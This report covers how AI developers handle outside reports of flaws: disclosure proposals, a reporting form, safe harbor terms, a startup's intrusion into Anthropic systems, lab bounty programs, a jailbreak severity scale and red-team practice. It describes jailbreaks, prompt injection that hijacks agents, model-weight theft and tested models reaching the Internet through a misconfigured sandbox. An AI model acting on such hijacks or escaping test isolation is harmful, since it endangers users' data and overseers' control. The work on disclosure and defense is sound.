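Cattell and colleagues propose replacing coordinated vulnerability disclosure with *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure*. The developer first publishes an extended model card, which states the model's purpose and limits. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside that stated intent and scope. Someone who finds a flaw reports it, an automated process helps reproduce it, and an independent panel settles disagreements.

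A developer could try to escape criticism by defining a model's purpose narrowly. Suppose the model card describes a writing aid, but thousands of people ask the model about medicines. If the developer could reject every report of a wrong dose as out of scope, reporting errors wouldn't help those people. Cattell and colleagues therefore want the scope to expand when an unforeseen use becomes common. This is a sensible protection, although a general-purpose chatbot has so many common uses that its model card might soon cover almost anything.

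The word "unexpected" also fits jailbreaks badly, since every developer expects some of them to work. *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This covers the stolen password, the nerve-agent recipe and the biased hiring model, and nobody has to decide first whether the problem belongs to safety or security. The definition draws on a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues on third-party reporting, which found that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable, so one organization's reports were of little direct use to another.

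*FLARE-AI*, also led by Longpre, surveyed 12 existing reporting systems belonging to AI developers, security agencies, and AI incident databases. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields.

| Reporting form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
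| OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | 5 | 9 to 20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23 to 29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17 to 30 | Yes |

A short form encourages people to report but may leave out what the recipient needs. Most reporting systems either have a field for only the model's name or leave further details to an open text box, though a developer may also need to know the version and whether the tester used the website, the API or another company's product. Only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center include a question about whether the finder has already gone public, information that recipients consider critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

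The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Nine of them worked for AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a simple form, while those who receive the reports wanted more information. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had found, and pointed out confusing terms and missing options.

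The resulting form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. A "yes" to the third stops the normal submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, so that nobody attaches illegal images. The person can download the finished report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers, or have it sent to developers, agencies and databases they choose. The system suggests recipients based on the affected model, and the recipients' software can read the report.

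This would save reporters a lot of work, but not everyone who receives a report may act on it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that an eavesdropper could learn about a user's conversation with a chatbot from the pattern of encrypted traffic. The researchers began notifying 28 model providers by hand in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had put defenses in place. Other providers declined to do so, and several still hadn't answered repeated messages when the researchers published their findings.

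Whisper Leak is a security flaw by almost any definition, so the difficulty of reaching many companies isn't limited to jailbreaks. Wide distribution carries an extra risk for jailbreaks, because each additional recipient could leak a working prompt. *FLARE-AI* recognizes that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason its system doesn't keep one. The paper does not yet measure whether the system increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs.

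### Safe harbor

People are less likely to report a flaw if the report could get them sued, prosecuted or banned. A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who test in good faith.

In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. This gives some protection to someone who probes a server, but a jailbreaker may face a different risk. Typing prompts into a chatbot with a valid account doesn't look much like breaking in, though it may well violate the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. An academic who studies a company's models for a living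 can't open another account under a false name as easily as a criminal can. A safe harbor for behavioral testing therefore has to protect researchers from account bans as well as prosecution.

Progress has been slow. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and said that many companies' policies discouraged it. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard terms that a company can adopt to authorize AI testing and protect the people doing it. HackerOne already had a safe harbor for security research, and it now provides separate statements for security research and AI research. CyberScoop reports that the new terms are meant for fields such as AI safety, where researchers study unintended behavior and outputs.

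The need for a second statement suggests that the old one did not clearly cover behavioral testing. But the new terms protect testers only if a company adopts them, and the company's promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose software the tester also touches. In August 2026, seven months after HackerOne's announcement, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought that people who discovered jailbreaks lacked a safe and reliable way to report them.

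### Cathedral and Anthropic

Even a company with a reporting program can find itself arguing with the people who use it. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and human resources, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

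Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its systems but said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The fullest account of the dispute is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Washington Post. Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the commercial tools. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully following its bounty program's rules, not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, and exaggerating the national security implications.

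Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with best practice for security research. It also says it reported its findings through Anthropic's program, told the software vendors, and kept their names out of its report for security reasons. If so, it followed most steps of coordinated disclosure. Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI company Cognition who reviewed the draft report for the Post, thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

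Both companies had reasons to shape the story, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and gains from a dramatic demonstration, and Anthropic was weeks away from listing its shares. Neither has published enough detail for an outsider to tell which rule Cathedral allegedly broke. Chowdhary describes the arrangement as a vulnerability disclosure program, which authorizes outsiders to test and report, while 凤凰网 calls it a bounty program, which also pays them and can have different terms.

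The argument seems to depend on questions that written rules could have settled in advance, such as whether Anthropic's permission covered other companies' software and how much a tester may look at after getting in. Opening one salary record proves that the salaries are exposed, so testers seldom have a good reason to open a hundred. Testers who use agents also need a complete log of what those agents did, because an agent can open many files before a person notices, and the testers may be unable to give a full account afterward.

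This dispute did not involve a jailbreak. Security's norms are older and more detailed than those for testing model behavior, but they still depend on both sides interpreting the rules the same way.

### Which norms to keep

Most disclosure norms work for both kinds of testing. Someone who gets a nerve-agent recipe from a chatbot, or finds unsecured access to a model's weights, should tell the developer privately before telling the public. The developer should have an obvious address for such reports, answer promptly, and promise not to punish people who stay within published rules. A disclosure deadline is useful because without one a company can ignore an embarrassing report indefinitely.

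The deadline has to mean something different for flaws that can't be completely fixed. A web server developer can reasonably promise a patch in 30 or 45 days, but a model developer can promise only to reduce the attack's success rate and to report by how much. At the deadline, the finder could publish the class of attack and the success rates measured before and after the fix, but withhold the exact prompt for as long as it still works on widely used models. Other researchers can't check the result without the prompt, but an independent body such as the UK AI Security Institute could check it for them.

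Jailbreak reports also need more evidence than a recording of one success, and they often need to go to more recipients. When the attack might work on other developers' models, the finder should warn those developers at the same time, starting with those whose models could do the most damage.

These changes also apply to some security findings. Training-data extraction targets an asset, but its history included a partial fix and a second company. The outdated FFmpeg program that Microsoft's testers found in an AI video application, by contrast, needed only an update. A developer that handles both kinds of report could therefore use one reporting form and choose the procedure by asking whether a complete fix exists, who else is affected and whether the details would help an attacker after the repair.

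## How the laboratories divide the work

Microsoft comes closest to handling both kinds of report in one place. OpenAI runs separate safety and security bounties, but the staff of the two programs sort reports together. Google has one reward panel for security and abuse but doesn't pay for jailbreaks, and Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks and network flaws through different channels. All four companies publish more about what they want from outsiders than about how they divide testing among their own employees.

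### What the companies pay outsiders to find

A bounty program's rules are good evidence of how a company divides the work, because the company has to tell outsiders in advance what it will and won't pay for. The rules are weaker evidence about internal testing. A company may leave something out of its bounty because employees or contractors already work on it.

| Program | Date of rules | Covers | Excludes |
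| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program (private) | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Other jailbreaks |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | October 2025 | Harmful changes to a user's account or data, data theft, model theft, some phishing | Jailbreaks, prompt injection by itself, alignment problems |
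| Anthropic Bug Bounty | May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, false statements by models |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | July 2026 | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | Jailbreaks with no cybersecurity risk |

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could do real harm without meeting the criteria for a security vulnerability. Staff from the safety and security programs sort the reports and can move them between programs. A report that a customer can reach data or features beyond their permissions, for instance, belongs in the security program.

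Much of the safety program concerns agents. OpenAI accepts a report if an attacker's text makes someone else's agent take a harmful action or leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easy to check. If an attack succeeds on 50 percent of attempts, an employee who tries it five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. But the threshold excludes weaker attacks that might still be worthwhile to a criminal. If a scammer emailed a hidden instruction to 1,000 people who use AI assistants, and it worked 6 percent of the time, it would hijack about 60 assistants.

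OpenAI won't pay for some jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. It runs private programs for more dangerous subjects. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. This helps keep working jailbreaks away from people who would misuse them, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether the public learns how many jailbreaks participants found.

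OpenAI's bounty now covers GPT-5.6. The reward is well above $14,200, FAR.AI's estimate of the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak, but the actual cost could be higher, so hunting for the bounty might not be profitable. A jailbreak that met FAR.AI's definition of universal might also fail the challenge OpenAI sets.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google pays according to what an attack achieves. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports a top reward of $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Bonuses can bring a single payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A prompt injection doesn't qualify by itself, but the finder could probably claim a reward if a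 hidden instruction made Gemini delete someone's calendar, because the program covers flaws in which interaction with a model is integral.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because a reward program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues." It wants the program to collect reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse problems. It asks people to report bad content through the feedback tools in its products and to include details of the model and context.

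Google's objection to jailbreaks seems to be mostly practical, since its older distinction between security vulnerabilities and abuse risks does not seem to explain the exclusion. In Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, while an abuse risk often comes with a feature that people want, so the company has to limit misuse without removing the feature. A jailbreak fits the description of an abuse risk fairly well, because it succeeds when a product has too few guardrails against misuse. Google pays for abuse reports, which a single panel now judges together with security reports.

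Google also pays for reports of model theft, but only up to $5,000, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. In its earlier criteria, Google (2023) accepted only attacks that extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Carlini and colleagues' attack would have been borderline, because it revealed a model's exact width but recovered its final layer only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix.

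Google's low reward for model theft, $5,000, makes sense because it is for theft by querying, which so far yields only a small part of a large model. Someone who reached the weights with a stolen password would not have needed to interact with a model, so they would presumably report an ordinary security flaw to a different Google program.

### Anthropic's two addresses

Anthropic separates penetration testing from behavioral elicitation more sharply than the other laboratories do. Its former disclosure policy excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and asked people to send jailbreaks to a separate email address. Anthropic closed that program on May 7 and directed vulnerability reports to its bug bounty, which covers only infrastructure and code (Anthropic, 2026). Jailbreaks still go to the separate address. Both sets of rules use "red teaming" to mean testing the model,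 the narrow usage CSET objected to in 2023.

The old policy also excluded systems run by outside suppliers. The May rules contain no such sentence, which may have contributed to the dispute with Cathedral.

Anthropic bars security testers from using many of the best methods for stealing Claude's weights, including phishing and other social engineering, compromises involving insiders, physical intrusion, account takeovers and the hijacking of outside code libraries. Testers must also stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and may not keep any data.

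These limits make sense for strangers, because Anthropic's staff couldn't easily tell a bounty hunter's phishing email from a criminal's. But they also make a bounty with no serious findings weak evidence of protection against the more capable attackers RAND describes. A developer needs a hired team with a written agreement to imitate those attackers.

Anthropic has also paid for jailbreaks through other programs. Its 2024 announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards. Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

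The separate channels suggest that separate teams read the reports, but one group could monitor both addresses. OpenAI's two programs, for example, share the work of sorting reports.

The three companies would probably respond differently to a report that a hidden instruction in an email had made an assistant send out private records. OpenAI would consider the report under its safety program if the attack worked at least half the time, and Google would probably treat the attack as data theft. Anthropic's response is harder to predict because the flaw lies partly in how the model responds, which its bounty excludes, and partly in the permissions that the surrounding code gives the model. Anthropic does accept reports of ways around the permission screen in Claude Code, its programming agent, but warns that many will duplicate problems it is already fixing.

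The size of a reward is a poor guide to how much harm a flaw could do. 0DIN, an outside program that buys reports of flaws in several companies' models, offers $15,000 for extracting a model's weights and $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak. But OpenAI offers ten times as much for a universal biology jailbreak as Google offers for model theft. A company may pay more for a flaw because it is rare or because its own staff have trouble finding it.

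### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards before releasing the model. SC Media reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. Two jailbreaks worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and useful to both defenders and attackers. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found nothing. The firm 10a Labs also tried for 20 hours, without success, to create ransomware with an older model, Opus 4.8, behind Fable's safeguards.

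A jailbreak nevertheless led to US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The 100,000 attempts had therefore provided less assurance than one would expect from so many. Bounty hunters don't try attacks at random, and many may try the same few ideas.

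After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for describing how serious a jailbreak is, so that companies and governments could discuss one in the same terms. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Reviewers give each jailbreak four scores:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
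- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but can't lower it.

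Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had discovered it before anyone else, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that makes a model find the same flaw today gets level 0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it and an attacker doesn't need the model to find it.

The scale's level names, from "none" to "critical," come from the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The scale also quantifies uplift, which attack success rates do not measure. A reviewer grading a cybersecurity jailbreak needs to know about hacking to score the capability gain, and about language models to score the ease of weaponization.

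Adding the scores can put a jailbreak that gives an attacker little on the same level as one that gives an attacker a lot, if the first is broader or easier to find. Reviewers can correct this by raising the level of the more dangerous one, but that depends on their judgment, and a shared scale is supposed to reduce that dependence.

### Microsoft's single team

Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, tests products for both security flaws and harmful content, and the company calls it one of the first in the industry to do so. The team concentrated at first on ordinary security flaws and attacks against older kinds of machine learning, and in 2021 its main work was still application security. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it then devoted a growing share of its operations to finding harmful content, while continuing to test for stolen data, leaked credentials and attackers running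 their own code.

By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. According to SC Media, 24 percent of the products were standalone models. The rest were applications, plugins and assistants that contained a model, and in these products software flaws and model behavior are hardest to test separately.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 red-team operations in 2025, a 1.5-fold increase on the previous year. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. If each operation covered one of them, the red team would have tested about 4 percent. This estimate is rough because the two periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but most products clearly depend on assessments by the people who build them.

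The product teams fix the problems that the red team finds. The red team also shares the work of deciding what to look for. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, it worked with the staff who review sensitive uses of AI, and together they identified jailbreaks, hidden instructions, harmful content and inaccuracy as the main risks. The product's developers then ran their own evaluations of those risks.

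Microsoft has one red team but two sets of internal rules, the Security Development Lifecycle for security and the Responsible AI Standard for other harms. It recently added the same threat-modeling methods for agents to both, and more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on these methods.

Reports from outsiders all go to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which received over 11,000 submissions in 2025. More than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Staff use one guide, the "bug bar," to categorize both kinds of case and rate their severity.

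| Outcome of cases in 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional security effects, such as disclosed information or extra privileges | 44.4% |
| "AI-derived harm" | 13.0% |
| Not a vulnerability, or not a safety harm | 35.4% |
| Not reproducible | 4.5% |
| "Defense in depth" | 2.7% |

The first and third rows combine several of Microsoft's categories. Security effects were more than three times as common as AI-derived harm. That ratio mostly reflects what outside researchers chose to report, so it doesn't update the figures on how the red team divides its own operations between safety and security.

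Microsoft hires outside help for subjects its staff know less well. Over the year, it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risks and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft's July 2026 announcement, adds a network called the External Red Team Alliance. In one part of the alliance, Microsoft funded 18 university laboratories on six continents to pursue research of their own choosing rather than test its products under contract. Another part recruits specialists who can join red-team operations directly.

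Microsoft's published operations show one team doing both security and behavioral testing on products. The team found an outdated video program in one application and tested how a chatbot treated people in distress. Outsiders sometimes cite Microsoft as proof that one team can do both jobs, but the published operations don't show the team trying to steal model weights from Microsoft's own network. Microsoft's general security staff may well do that work, though this is a guess.

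### Safeguards and security in safety documents

The developers' safety documents tend to discuss safeguards and security under separate headings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on safety mitigations and a separate chapter on security risk management. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly separates deployment measures, which limit misuse, from security measures, which protect the weights. Google may not divide its testers the same way. When it introduced its AI red team in 2023, it described the team as closely aligned with its traditional security red teams.

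One discovery about a model can require both kinds of protection. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown vulnerabilities in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. An attacker could use this ability by jailbreaking Astra or stealing its weights.

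OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring. If a classifier stopped 90 percent of these requests and its failures were independent of the model's, only 0.085 × 0.1, or 0.85 percent, would succeed. In practice the failures probably overlap, because a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the classifier.

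OpenAI describes testing Astra's safeguards with jailbreak attempts by its own staff and outsiders, new attacks by its automated red-teaming models, and jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The company had said earlier, in cybersecurity plans reported by ITPro, that it would hire outside red-teaming organizations.

On security, OpenAI has mostly described measures such as isolated testing environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Elsewhere, it mentions controls on outgoing data and a program to guard against disloyal insiders.

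An outsider can't judge from these lists how well the measures would withstand an attack. OpenAI has a plausible reason for publishing less about security, because a detailed account of a successful break-in could show attackers where to try next, while a refusal rate gives them little help. As a result, outsiders can compare two models' resistance to jailbreaks much more easily than two companies' resistance to theft.

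The June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers red-teaming of the cyber safeguards by Anthropic staff and outsiders. Anthropic explains that when Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber task, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. A jailbreaker therefore has to get past the classifiers to use Fable 5's greater skill.

For a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic kept the protections of ASL-3, a level in its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 covers both safeguards against weapons-related misuse and security for the model weights, including the limit on outgoing bandwidth, though Anthropic sends outside reports about these two areas to different places.

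### Tests that need their own security

Measuring a model's hacking ability can create a security problem. OpenAI describes incidents in which outside testers ran its models under conditions unlike ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents Internet access so they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and had the cyber classifiers turned off to measure what the models could do without them. The testing company Irregular had meant to keep its hacking exercises off the Internet, but a configuration error let the models connect.

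Both tests measured the models' abilities, but running them safely depended on network controls. A team that knows how to elicit a model's best hacking may not know how to build an environment the model can't escape. Penetration testers could check the environment before a test, much as they would check a customer's network.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened and red-teamed its own research environments. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. The pause followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had used its own models to test how well its training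 environment was isolated.

This is security-style testing, but the possible intruder is the model, so the testers also need to understand how the model behaves.

### What governments require and test

The EU's AI Act requires both kinds of work from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and a separate provision requires them to protect the models and the physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The code of practice that explains how to comply covers both in one chapter, "Safety and Security," but makes safety mitigations and security mitigations separate commitments. CSET had feared that a vague requirement to red-team would let developers comply with prompts alone, but prompts alone couldn't satisfy both of these requirements.

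The work of the British and American institutes overlaps. In 2025, OpenAI worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, on the security of agents, while the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. But the British institute also measures hacking ability, as it did for Claude Opus 5, and Microsoft has agreements with both institutes that cover attempts to misuse its models or bypass their safeguards.

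Most of this work examines models and agents, despite the institutes' names. As the companies describe them, none of these arrangements involves a government team trying to steal a developer's weights. Such tests may still happen, since a developer and a security agency would both have good reasons to keep them secret.
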